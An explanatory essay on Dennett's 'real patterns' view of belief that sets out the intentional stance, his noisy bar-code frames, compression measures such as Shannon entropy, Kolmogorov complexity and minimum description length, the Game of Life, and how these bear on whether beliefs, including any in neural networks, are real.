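# Real patterns, compression and the middle ground between instrumentalism and realism about beliefs

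## What is at issue when people ask whether beliefs are real?

Philosophers of mind use the word "belief" for the attitude people have toward anything they take to be true. A belief in this sense need not be religious, firmly held or consciously in mind. Most adults believe that they have a head, for example, but seldom think about it. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether these states exist and what sort of thing they would be. Jerry Fodor and Daniel Dennett set the terms of much of the modern dispute. Fodor held that beliefs are structures inside the head that cause behaviour, sentences in an inner "language of thought". Dennett held that they are real in a milder way, as patterns that anyone can find in what people do. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) is the best-known statement of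 that view.

### Beliefs, desires and prediction

Sydney walks to the fridge. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give the everyday explanation that she thought there was beer in the fridge and wanted one. Each of these states combines an attitude (believing or wanting) with a content that a sentence can state (that there is beer in the fridge, or that she has a beer). Philosophers call them propositional attitudes because a proposition is what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives them the general form "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. The attitude can change while the proposition stays the same. For example, Sydney's flatmate may hope, doubt or fear that there is beer in the fridge.

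Sydney goes to the fridge only because she both wants a beer and believes there is one in it. If she does not want a beer, she stays where she is, and if she believes the fridge is empty, she may go to the shop. What a person with a given belief will do depends on everything else she believes and wants, which is why it has proved so hard to define a belief by a matching piece of behaviour.

Taken together, though, beliefs and desires support surprisingly good predictions. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagines someone listening as a Mrs. Gardner answers the telephone. The listener learns from her side of the conversation that the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and hears her ask him to pick up a bottle of wine. The listener can now predict that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a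 bottle. Dennett also imagines a Martian with perfect physics, who makes the same prediction by calculating the motion of particles. The Martian has to work out, among many other things, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision, while the listener doesn't need to know about the intersection at all.

Dennett grants that the method has limits. It may well predict which side a politician will take in a speech, but not the exact words, and it works poorly for people who deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs. His evidence consists of familiar and invented cases, with no measured rate of success. But the parties do not disagree about the reliability of folk psychology. Dennett notes that even Paul Churchland, who expects neuroscience to do away with beliefs altogether, has praised its predictive record as unsurpassed.

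### The apparent choice

The obvious explanation for this success is that people have beliefs inside them which make them act as they do. Whether you believe there is milk in the fridge seems to be a plain fact about you, and it is natural to suppose that this fact comes down to the state of your brain. A sufficiently advanced physiologist could then establish it even if you kept silent or lied. On this picture, asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether she has a virus. Dennett describes the prevailing assumption as being that beliefs must be "vindicated along with the viruses or banished along with the banshees". If the physiologist found nothing of the kind, we would have to conclude that there had never been any beliefs.

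Realism about beliefs is the view that people really have them, so a statement about what someone believes can be true in the same way as any other statement of fact. Eliminativism is the view that there are no beliefs, and that people will stop thinking the word refers to anything, as happened with "witch" and with "phlogiston", the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. Instrumentalism is the view that belief talk is a useful tool for prediction and need not describe anything real, so we can keep using it without asking what it corresponds to in the world.

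The claim that beliefs are real is weaker than the claim that each belief is a separate item in the head, though the two are easy to confuse. Mandelbaum and Ballarini count as realists both philosophers who take beliefs to be inner representations and those who identify them with patterns of dispositions, roughly as we think of personality traits. We accept that an extravert is really extraverted without expecting to find a single inner state that is her extraversion.

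A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests which of these views a reader finds more natural. An alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Nobody knows what is inside him, but it still seems right to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Readers who think his behaviour settles the matter will regard the contents of his head as incidental, while those who want to look inside before deciding are already partway to Fodor's view. The example cannot show who is right, because it relies on the intuition in dispute, but it does show that someone can believe in beliefs without believing in inner sentences.

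### One chess computer, three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) approached the question by asking how a human opponent might predict a chess computer's next move. The opponent might need to predict, for example, whether the computer will take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook a few moves later. Dennett distinguished three strategies for making such predictions, which he called stances.

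From the physical stance, one predicts the computer's move from the actual state of its hardware and the laws of nature, following the electrical energy from the keyboard through every circuit until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle, and it is the only stance from which one can foresee a breakdown, such as a computer printing nothing because it is standing in flood water. But ordinary play involves far too many variables for this method to be practical.

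Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and relies on knowing what the parts are for. With a copy of the program, she can follow its instructions by hand to work out the move it will produce. She can choose how finely to divide the machine, from transistors and switches up to the routines that generate strategies and test their consequences. Her prediction will be correct as long as nothing breaks.

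An opponent who has neither the wiring diagram nor the program can still predict the computer's move by asking what the best move would be, given the rules of chess, the aim of winning and the machine's information about the board. The computer "wants" to keep its rook and "knows" that it would lose the rook by taking the knight, so it will leave the knight alone. Taking this intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expecting it to do what such an agent ought to do. It is the riskiest of the three stances because the predictor assumes both that the machine is in working order and that its programmers did their job well. A flaw in the program may lead to a blunder that reasoning about good chess would not predict. The stance often doesn't single out one move, but it narrows the options, since perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in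 a typical position have any merit.

A person can take different stances toward the same machine at different times, such as when she plays against it and when she repairs it. In his *Précis of The Intentional Stance* (2010), a summary of his 1987 book, Dennett calls anything that people can predict and explain from the intentional stance an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

In 1971 Dennett used another example to draw out an important consequence of the phrase about innards. If a thousand American mathematicians are asked what seven times five is, he would bet that more than nine hundred will say thirty-five. He can predict this without a theory of how their brains do arithmetic, assuming only that they are well enough put together to get the answer right and to want to. Dennett argued that the prediction's success therefore cannot count for or against any particular account of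 what goes on inside them. If he is right, the inference from "belief talk works" to "there are beliefs in the head" is much less direct than the milk example made it look.

### How Dennett acquired a label and tried to lose it

The 1971 paper was easy to read as instrumentalist. Dennett wrote that he was defining intentional systems as those one can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, without claiming that they really have any. One could call the ascribed states "beliefs or belief-analogues or information complexes or Intentional whatnots" and the result of the calculation would be the same. He treated the decision to adopt the intentional stance as a practical one.

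Dennett went further during the following decade. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s that was later reprinted, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) called him "a self-professed instrumentalist" and quoted him relegating beliefs to the role of "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action. Dennett had also borrowed the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between *illata*, things that a theory infers to exist, such as atoms, and *abstracta*, constructs that belong to a way of calculating. He put beliefs among the abstracta.

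One of Dennett's examples, which Stich retells, illustrates the position. Mary is a person. Ruth is a robot whose inner processes copy Mary's as closely as you like. Sally is a robot that produces the same actions as Ruth but runs a quite different program, so her delays and slips may not match Mary's. Anyone who predicts what Mary will do from a list of her beliefs and desires can use the same list to predict Ruth and Sally equally well, so the list doesn't show which program is running.

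Stich saw why this view was attractive. Dennett thought that people can be responsible for their actions only if they have beliefs and intentions. Suppose that believing snow is white were a certain type of brain state or piece of program, and scientists found that the people who believe it have no such state or program in common. It would seem to follow that there is no such thing as believing that snow is white, and that people are not responsible for their actions. If talk of beliefs implies nothing about the inside of the head, no such discovery can threaten it. But Stich also complained, with some justice, that Dennett habitually made bold claims and then took them back. Dennett promised to make ordinary mental notions respectable, and scarcely a page later declared himself an eliminative materialist about them.

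In 1981 Dennett took up an objection from Robert Nozick that shows the trouble with the instrumentalist reading. Martians clever enough to predict everything people do from physics alone would have no use for the intentional stance. If having beliefs were only a matter of somebody finding it useful to ascribe them, people would have beliefs relative to one another but not relative to the Martians, and whether someone has beliefs would depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett found that result intolerable. He admitted that his presentation of the view had sometimes encouraged it, and said that he now wanted to discourage it.

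Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something. They could predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes when dialing to order 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they also saw that countless other movements by other people would have had the same effect on the market, they would miss a regularity that exists whether or not anyone notices it. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter. Dennett later called his use of the word "instrumentalism" a tactical error. By 1991 he was declining to say whether his view was a kind of instrumentalism or realism, because he thought the view was clearer than either label.

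The reply answers the charge that beliefs exist only in the observer's interpretation. It leaves open what kind of thing the Martians have missed, and Dennett used a comparison to address that question.

### Centres of gravity and lost socks

Dennett proposed that beliefs are like centres of gravity. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, he explains the idea with household objects. A book pushed across a chair falls when its centre of gravity is no longer above the seat. "Because its center of gravity is so low" is a good explanation of why a lamp does not tip over, and it competes with "because it's nailed to the table". Yet a centre of gravity has no mass or colour. If someone sticks bubble gum on the handle of a water pitcher, the pitcher's centre of gravity jumps to a new place without passing through the points between. Even if a machine's centre of gravity always coincided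 with one iron atom in its crankshaft, it would be a mistake to say that it *was* that atom. Dennett called a centre of gravity "a theorist's fiction", but one with a legitimate place in serious physics.

Critics objected to the comparison from opposite sides. Peter Smith, in a 1988 review that Dennett quotes, thought that talk of centres of gravity was strictly false. The attraction between the Earth and the Moon does not involve two point masses, and treating it as if it did is a useful simplification, or, in Dennett's paraphrase, a useful fiction. Fred Dretske, also in 1988, declared himself a realist about centres of gravity. The Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, but these pulls add up to a resultant force that acts through a point.

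Dennett remarked that on an optimistic view the two criticisms cancel out, but this does not adequately answer Smith. Smith's second point was that if centres of gravity are approximations, they approximate a more exact truth that can be stated without mentioning them. Dennett thinks beliefs are different, because someone who describes people without mentioning beliefs misses a real pattern. So the comparison helps him only if Dretske is right, or nearly right, about centres of gravity.

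An exact definition is not enough to justify calling an abstract point real. Dennett illustrated this with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses all the socks he has ever lost. This point has a location and a definition as good as any in physics, and as an abstract object it has the same standing as a centre of gravity. But no one has any reason to care where it is, because nothing else depends on it. An engineer who knows where a crane's centre of gravity lies, by contrast, can say whether the crane will fall over. Dennett therefore set aside the question of whether abstract objects exist and asked which of them deserve a place in our account of the world because they help to represent real forces and properties.

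Some attributions of belief are as useless as Dennett's lost sock centre. In 1981 Dennett gave the example of the lectern at which he was speaking. We could say that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. But we already knew that it would not move, and we chose the belief and desire to fit. Mrs. Gardner's telephone call is different because the listener learns something about the next hour that she had no other practical way of finding out.

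The analogy between beliefs and centres of gravity is still weaker in one respect than Dennett's use of it suggests. Physicists can calculate a centre of gravity from the way an object's mass is distributed, but nobody has a formula that derives a list of beliefs from the state of a brain. The case for the reality of beliefs therefore has to rest on predictive success alone, whereas in physics the formula supports the case as well. In 1991 Dennett tried to supply a more exact standard, according to which a pattern is real if it allows the data to be described more briefly than a complete record would.

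### Neural networks

The question of whether beliefs are real now also arises for artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. While such a network processes an input, it computes a series of long lists of numbers, each called an activation. Interpretability research looks for meaningful structure in these lists, such as a combination of numbers that rises whenever the text concerns a particular city. Mandelbaum and Ballarini observe that in the older literature, a thermostat or a chess computer counted as having beliefs only for philosophers who cared more about dispositions than inner structure, or else in a borrowed sense of the word. Large language models might qualify on stricter theories as well, if their inner representations are rich enough. They are also much easier to inspect than a brain. Researchers can record every number in an activation, alter some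 of them and see what the network does differently, so they can check for the inner structure that Fodor demanded. But the structures they find are mathematical constructions out of many numbers, much as a centre of gravity is a construction out of many masses. It takes further argument to show that any particular one is better than an arbitrary construction, such as the centre of somebody's lost socks.

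## What makes a pattern real rather than imagined?

Dennett introduced his standard with six small black-and-white pictures, which he called frames. One program printed all six, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row it alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, which without errors would give five black squares with white squares between them. Dennett called this pattern "bar code". The program also printed some dots in the wrong colour, and the share of wrong dots varied between frames. Notes on the reprint of the paper in Bedau and Humphreys's anthology *Emergence* (2008) list the share as 25% in frame A, 10% in B, 25% in C, 1% in D, 33% in E and 50% in F.

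In D the squares are almost perfect. In F no one can see them, because each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so its colour is no guide to what it would have been without the noise. Dennett thought we should take seriously the apparent contradiction in the phrase "indiscernible pattern", since a pattern is by definition something that could in principle be recognised. He therefore resisted saying that bar code is still somewhere in F, though anyone who knows how F was made may want to say so.

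Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, points out that "noise" can mean a disturbance that spoils a clean signal, or something like the hiss on an old tape, which is part of the recording from the start, so that no clean version ever existed. Dennett's frames are noisy in the first sense, but Brons argues that his question only makes sense if we treat them as noisy in the second. The question is whether bar code is really there in the frame or is only our idealisation. Human behaviour presents the same problem, since nobody has a clean version to compare it with.

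Dennett made the question precise by imagining sending a frame to someone else. The crudest method is to send the bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn. This takes 900 bits and works equally well for any picture. But the sender could describe frame D as bar code with a short list of exceptions, which takes far fewer bits. In Dennett's view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

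That last clause separates being real from being noticed. People spot left-right symmetry at a glance but often miss it in a picture tilted by a few degrees. Expert chess players remember positions from real games much better than random arrangements of the same pieces, while novices find both equally hard. If someone rewrote the dots of frame B in hexadecimal (base 16), hardly anyone would suspect a pattern, although the data would be the same. An observer finds the short description more easily in some of these cases than in others, but it exists either way.

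### How many bits bar code saves

The obvious way to describe a noisy frame is to state the pattern and then list the wrong dots. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes ten bits, because nine bits can distinguish only 512. Frame D has nine wrong dots, so its list takes 90 bits. Frame B has 90 wrong dots, so its list takes 900 bits, which is as many as recording every dot in the frame individually.

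If we take the list of exceptions literally, the list for F would take about 4,500 bits, five times as many as the bit map, and D would be the only frame in which bar code was real. This contradicts Dennett, who wrote that a description of this kind would be only trivially longer than the bit map for F and treated A to E as showing a real pattern.

A better code rescues his conclusion. Much of the list's length goes on the order of the exceptions, which makes no difference to the picture. Suppose instead that sender and receiver agree on a numbering of all the ways to choose ninety dots out of 900. There are about 2^418 of these, so a number 418 bits long picks out the right one, and ten more bits tell the receiver that there are ninety wrong dots. For a share p of wrong dots, a code like this needs close to 900 × H(p) bits, where

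H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

H(p) is the Shannon entropy, which here is the average number of bits per dot needed to identify which dots are wrong. It is zero when there is no noise and rises to one bit per dot when half the dots are wrong.

| Frame | Wrong dots | Bits to list each one | Bits with a code that exploits the noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9 (1%) | 90 | 73 |
| B | 90 (10%) | 900 | 422 |
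| A and C | 225 (25%) | 2,250 | 730 |
| E | 297 (33%) | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 450 (50%) | 4,500 | 900 |

Both methods need a few dozen more bits to describe bar code itself. With the better code, frames A to E all take fewer bits than the bit map and F just fails to, as Dennett said. A pattern can therefore be real even if the first code we think of fails to compress it. Patterns can also be more or less real. D saves around 800 bits and E fewer than 80, before subtracting the bits needed to describe the pattern. Tyler Millhouse, who has since proposed a stricter criterion, illustrates this with six noisy checkerboards, reproduced in Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* Each takes up 65 KB as a plain image. Compressed, they take up 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB as the noise increases.

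In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, De Rooij and Vitányi tried something very close to Dennett's example on a computer. They drew a black-and-white cross on a grid of 64 by 64 dots and flipped 377 of the 4,096 dots, or about 9%. The common compression program gzip made little use of the cross, shortening the picture only from 4,096 bits to 4,008. De Rooij and Vitányi then searched for simpler pictures that came close to the noisy one. They scored each candidate by adding the bits needed to describe it to the bits needed to specify how many dots it got wrong and which ones, using the same kind of numbering as above. The candidate with the lowest total took 260 bits and differed from the original clean cross in only three dots. By the entropy formula, specifying the dots it got wrong takes about 1,800 more bits, so the whole description is roughly half as long as the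 bit map.

The search program had no prior information that the picture contained a cross. A simpler method, which flips any dot that differs from at least five of its eight neighbours, left forty dots wrong. The search program's result is good evidence that counting bits can separate pattern from noise in practice, at least when the pattern is very simple. Counting bits worked less well on a noisy grey picture of a mouse. The picture with the lowest total was cruder than the best one the search had found, and faint patches of structure remained in what had been discarded as noise. De Rooij and Vitányi blamed their compression algorithm, which was also better at describing rectangles than circles, though a circle is not really more complicated.

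### The shortest possible description

Dennett took his notion of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who counts a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string x and then stops. A string of a million repetitions of "01" has low complexity, because the program needs little more than the two digits and the number of repetitions, which takes about twenty bits to write.

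The entropy figures in the table differ in kind from Kolmogorov complexity. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains that Shannon's measure is based on the best code for a given probability distribution, while Kolmogorov's allows any program that prints the data. The table assumes that the wrong dots fall at random. If they follow a rule, a program could use it to describe the data in fewer bits.

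Dennett says the noise in his frames was pseudo-random, and he explains in a footnote that a computer's "random number generator" is really a small subroutine. Running it again from the same starting value reproduces the same digits. So if the printing program, the subroutine and the starting value together fit into fewer than 900 bits, even frame F has a short description and contains a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, though he does not draw this conclusion. The pattern would be bar code combined with one particular stream of pseudo-random noise, rather than bar code alone. Brons recreated the frames with genuinely random numbers, so his version of F almost certainly has no such description.

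Nobody can find this out in general by calculation, because K is not computable. A computer could run every possible program in parallel, starting with the shortest, and find shorter and shorter descriptions by noting which programs printed the frame. But some shorter programs would always still be running, and there is no general method for telling whether they will ever stop. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as an asymmetry, since we can show that a string is compressible by producing a short description, but cannot in general prove that a description is the shortest. A failed search for a pattern therefore leaves open whether one exists. Dennett's phrase about what anyone can concoct makes the reality of patterns independent of us, but it also means that we may never be able to show that a pattern is absent.

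Almost all of the 2^900 possible frames have little or no pattern, however hard we look for one. A description that saves k bits or more is at most 900 − k bits long, and there are fewer than 2^(901−k) strings of bits that short. Each string can describe only one frame, so fewer than one frame in 2^(k−1) can save k bits or more. For a saving of ten bits, that is fewer than one in 512, and for a hundred bits it is fewer than one in 2^99. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* gives the same argument for strings of any length and describes the strings that hardly shorten at all as "patternless". Because almost every possible frame is of this kind, a large saving is very unlikely to be an accident.

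### Why a name is not a description

Dennett requires the name of a frame to belong to a general system for describing frames. Otherwise, the sender could seem to compress a frame by transmitting only the letter "F", since a receiver who knew the names of the six frames would know which picture to print. Naming every possible 900-dot frame would take names up to 900 bits long, so nothing would be gained. A receiver who keeps a catalogue of only the six frames has already had to store 5,400 bits of pictures.

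This reply is nearly right, but it needs one more condition. A code could use a single 0 to mean frame F and a 1 to mean that an ordinary bit map follows. This code is general, since it can transmit any frame. It takes 901 bits for every frame except F, which takes only one bit even if its dots are random.

The same difficulty affects Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages, a string's complexity in one differs from its complexity in the other by at most a constant c, which is the same for every string. This holds because a program written in one language will run in the other if we put a fixed-length translator in front of it. The translator hardly matters for very long strings, but c can be large, which makes a real difference for short ones (*Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity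 and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility*, 2012).

A frame of 900 dots is a short string, and the saving for E is so small that a change of language could easily cancel it. The saving for D is much safer. The language must be chosen without regard to the particular data, because otherwise anyone could make any frame compressible by building that frame into the language. Under this rule, the counting argument applies, and a short description is evidence of a real pattern.

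### Paying for the rule and for its mistakes

Since no one can compute K, people who want to compare patterns need a measure they can actually use. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, proposes to replace it with total description length:

L(M) + L(D | M).

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state a model M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to recover the data D once the receiver has the model. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest total, L(M) + L(D | M). For frame B, the model is "bar code" and L(D | M) is the about 422 bits needed to identify the wrong dots. We can compute this total once we choose which models to compare and how to encode them.

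Gładziejewski illustrates the idea with the sixteen-digit string 0110111001101110. One model repeats "01" eight times, which takes two bits to state but gets ten digits wrong. Another repeats "01101111" twice, which takes eight bits and gets two digits wrong. Ignoring the words "repeat n times" and counting one bit per mistake, he gets totals of 12 and 10 bits, compared with 16 for copying out the string. The second model is better because its lower total reflects a better balance between brevity and accuracy.

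The example also shows how much the result depends on which models are compared. The string is "01101110" written twice, so a model that Gładziejewski does not consider takes eight bits and makes no mistakes. He counts one bit per mistake for convenience, but this is too low, because the receiver has to know which digits are wrong and identifying one digit out of sixteen takes four bits. With four bits per mistake, the model with two mistakes takes 16 bits, the same as copying the string, while the exact model still takes eight.

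The measure is closely related to probability. In an optimal code, something with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits, so an event with a one-in-eight chance takes three bits. The total description length is then −log₂ P(M) − log₂ P(D | M), and by Bayes's rule the model M that minimizes it is also the most probable model given the data D.

Gładziejewski uses this to extend Dennett's idea to perception. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its models when the predictions fail. If the theory is right, learning about the world amounts to finding short descriptions of sensory data. A door, as we perceive it, is a pattern that links how it looks from different angles, how it sounds when knocked on and how it resists a push. This part of the argument depends on a disputed theory, and Gładziejewski notes that some of the theory's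 supporters treat its mathematics as a useful model rather than a literal account of the brain.

He accepts the surprising consequence that if a computer fed a brain in a vat exactly the same sensory signals as you receive, the door in the simulated world would be as real a pattern as yours, because the same descriptions would compress both streams of data equally well. Conversely, bar code helped produce the data in frame F but left no trace in them. Compressibility is a fact about the data, and we cannot infer from it alone what produced them.

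### Exact and inexact descriptions

So far the receiver has had to recover every dot, but often we want less than that. Dennett distinguishes three attitudes to a noisy frame. If we want an exact copy, we describe frame A as bar code with certain exceptions. If we care how much noise there is but not where it falls, we describe both A and C as bar code with 25% noise. If we ignore the noise, we simply call A bar code.

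Sometimes people want to remove the noise altogether, as in Dennett's example of a copy editor correcting a sentence full of wrong vowels. Correcting it requires knowledge that is not in the sentence. De Rooij and Vitányi added 68 random typing errors to a passage from *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, then gave their program the rest of the novel's first two chapters as background, because correcting spelling is not practical without such background.

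An inexact description can be very short. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* observes that even randomness is highly compressible if we only want to reproduce its statistics; for example, we can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. Brevity alone therefore can't show that a pattern is real. "Half black and half white, at random" is a very short description of frame F, but it fits almost every other possible frame equally well. When we test whether a pattern is real in Dennett's sense, we have to add the length needed to describe the exceptions, even if we don't intend to send them. Once the pattern has passed that test, we can leave them out.

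### Two gamblers

Two people can find different patterns in the same data because they tolerate different amounts of noise. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on plain bar code, with as much noise as in frame E, so he expects to lose about a third of the time. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones dismisses as noise. His rule is much more complicated, but it fails only 5% of the time. Brown says that his pattern is more real and that Jones's is mere appearance. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich with a simpler system, because he can place more bets at good odds, and that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

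Betting is a good test here for a mathematical reason. Powell, in *Patterns and Noise*, credits Shannon with the remark that an effective compressor is also an effective gambler. Suppose that both men bet at even odds and stake the share of their money that makes it grow fastest in the long run, which is 1 − 2p for someone who is wrong with probability p. Their money then doubles, on average, 1 − H(p) times per bet. This equals the number of bits per dot that the pattern saves, not counting the bits needed to state the pattern. Jones stakes 34% each time and doubles his money about every twelve bets. Brown stakes 90% and doubles his in fewer than two. Jones has to place more than eight times as many bets to keep up, which he may well manage if his rule is that much quicker to apply.

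Dennett concludes that there may be no ground for calling one of them right and the other wrong. That is correct if the question is whether their patterns are real, since both do better than chance. But description length gives us a way to rank them. Over 900 dots, Jones's exceptions take about 823 bits and Brown's about 258, so Brown's total is shorter as long as his rule takes less than about 565 bits more to state than Jones's. Because each rule is stated only once, ten times as much data would allow ten times as many extra bits. If the regularity holds up, Brown will eventually have the better description. Jones still has a reason beyond taste to prefer his own pattern, because the bit count leaves out the time and effort of working out each prediction.

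The example is also fairly easy, because Brown's pattern includes Jones's. Brown's pattern is bar code plus a rule about the exceptions, so the two men can disagree only about how much detail is worth having. It would be harder to accept both patterns if they divided up the data in incompatible ways.

Dennett thinks that trade-offs like this are everywhere in nature, and that evolution and culture have usually made them for us. In an example he takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over an area of ants. Scientists deliberately make the same kind of trade-off when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday engineering, accepting a small error in return for much easier calculations. Gładziejewski adds that in predictive processing the mathematics fixes the balance between simplicity and accuracy,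 because the quantity that the brain is supposed to minimise contains a term for each. But it fixes that balance only for a given kind of internal model, and the kind a creature has depends on its evolution, development and learning.

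## How can beliefs be real patterns in behaviour?

The bar code pattern is easy to draw, so anyone can compare a noisy frame with a clean one. But the patterns we describe when we talk about beliefs are spread over years of behaviour, and nobody can draw them. Dennett therefore introduced an intermediate example, the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Horton Conway. Dennett thought every philosophy student should know the game well.

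### The Game of Life

The Game of Life runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and time advances in ticks. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. A single rule determines each cell's state at the next tick. If exactly two of its neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off.

Three "on" cells in a horizontal row, with everything around them off, become a vertical column at the next tick. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each, so they come on. One tick later the column becomes a row again. Four "on" cells in a square never change. A long diagonal line loses a cell from each end at every tick until nothing is left.

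The Game of Life has no noise, chance events or hidden parts, so anyone who applies the rule patiently can predict the whole grid without error, however far ahead. In Dennett's terms, the physical stance works perfectly.

The glider, an arrangement of five cells, reappears after four ticks in the same shape, one cell further down and one further to the right. Someone who knows this can work out in her head that an undisturbed glider will be a hundred cells further down and a hundred further to the right after 400 ticks. If she used only the rule, she would have to check about 25 cells in and around the glider at every tick, or some 10,000 checks.

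The new description also brings in new objects. A glider moves, although no cell in Life does. Another arrangement, the eater, destroys a glider that runs into it and returns to its own shape in four ticks. But statements about gliders and eaters hold only "usually", or "provided nothing gets in the way", because a few stray cells from an earlier collision can break either of them. The rule for cells has no such exceptions.

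In principle, gliders and eaters are enough to build a universal Turing machine, a simple kind of computer that can carry out any computation. Dennett cites an estimate by the writer William Poundstone that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10^13 cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and a viewer far enough away to see all of it would see only a haze. Because the machine can run any program, Dennett supposes that it runs one that plays chess against itself.

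Someone who guesses that the haze is a computer can stop following gliders and think about symbols and machine states instead, predicting the next state from the program. Her prediction can fail if she has misread which streams of gliders stand for which symbols, or if debris drifts in and wrecks the machine. If she also guesses that the computer is playing chess, she can ignore the program, work out White's best move (say, rook takes queen), and predict the stream of gliders that stands for it. This adds the usual risk of the intentional stance, that the program may play badly.

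Thinking of a good move takes far less computation than calculating every cell. Dennett compares it with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. That requires roughly 10^18 applications of the rule, which would take a computer about thirty years at a billion per second.

Dennett calls this saving "compression", as he did with the dot frames, but the chess player's description mostly saves work rather than length. The starting grid and the rule are already a short description of everything that will ever happen in a Life world, and talk of chess does not make it much shorter. Saving work matters more to people, since a short description is no use to someone who would need thirty years to get a prediction from it.

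Somebody wrote the chess program in this example, and it presumably keeps track of the pieces in symbols that an investigator could find. So a chess player can be a real pattern in a world that consists of nothing but cells, but we cannot tell from this case whether the same pattern could exist without any such symbols.

### From a thrown brick to real beliefs

Anyone can predict that a man will duck if you throw a brick at him. He sees it coming, believes it will hit him and does not want it to. Nobody could make this prediction by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from his optic nerve to his muscles. Dennett thinks that predicting from beliefs and desires saves about as much computation here as in the Life world. It is also risky in the same way, because the man may be daydreaming or have decided to show that he is not afraid.

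Dennett builds his argument for mild realism from cases like this. People predict one another successfully by ascribing beliefs and desires. If behaviour were random, no method of prediction would do better than chance, so behaviour must have some order that this method exploits. This order exists whether or not anyone notices it, just as bar code was already in frame D before anyone saw it. An ascription of belief describes part of that order, correctly or incorrectly. So some statements about what people believe are true, and their truth does not depend on finding a separate item in the brain for each belief.

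All the parties accept the first step, and the second is hard to deny. But the second step shows only that there is some order, and people can use an order to make predictions while describing it wrongly. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the planets with a system of circles upon circles that does not exist. Dennett can answer that belief talk, as he understands it, makes no claim about hidden machinery, so it cannot be wrong in the way those astronomers were. This answer relies on a view of belief that Engel (1995) sets out in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*. On this view, "X believes that p" is true if and only if an interpreter who took the intentional stance could ascribe that belief to X so as to predict what X does. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have a belief is to be well interpreted as having it. Someone who accepts it can accept Dennett's whole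 argument, while someone who rejects it will conclude only that belief talk tracks something. Dennett himself aimed only to show that his view was "quite possibly right", by showing that a parallel view is right about simpler cases.

The philosopher John Haugeland attacked the third step, the claim that the pattern is there no matter who looks. He complained that Dennett sometimes defines a pattern as something an observer could recognise and sometimes as something independent of all observers. Dennett replied in *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993) that the two definitions coincide, because any non-random series has a pattern that some possible observer could recognise. He counted among the possible observers a "maximal observer", the whole universe considered as a single observer. He used "recognise" to mean only telling things apart and reacting to them differently.

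This makes patterns objective, but it gives observers almost no role in determining what counts as a pattern. If the maximal observer can recognise every regularity, then "recognisable by the maximal observer" just means "not random". Dennett said in 1991 that he liked the word "pattern" partly because of its loose link to observers. After this reply, that link concerns only how human beings find a pattern, not whether the pattern is real.

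Dennett thinks behaviour can be orderly even if nothing in the head follows the rules that interpreters use. He compares this to birds' wings, which conform to the principles of aerodynamics although those principles are not written down anywhere in a bird. Natural selection has kept the wings that work. He thinks selection and learning have shaped people's thinking in a similar way, so that they mostly do what it would be rational to do. He quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought Aristotle's account of practical reasoning describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". She thought it would generally be absurd to read the account as a description of actual mental processes.

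### Can a pattern cause anything?

Several people who read a draft of *Real Patterns* thought it implied that beliefs have no effects. Dennett replied in a footnote that their notion of causation was too simple, and that whoever finds a predictive pattern of this sort has "ipso facto" discovered a causal power. His example is a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will believe they can eat for free. Changing the sign's colour or typeface will affect the size of the crowd less than changing what passers-by take the sign to mean.

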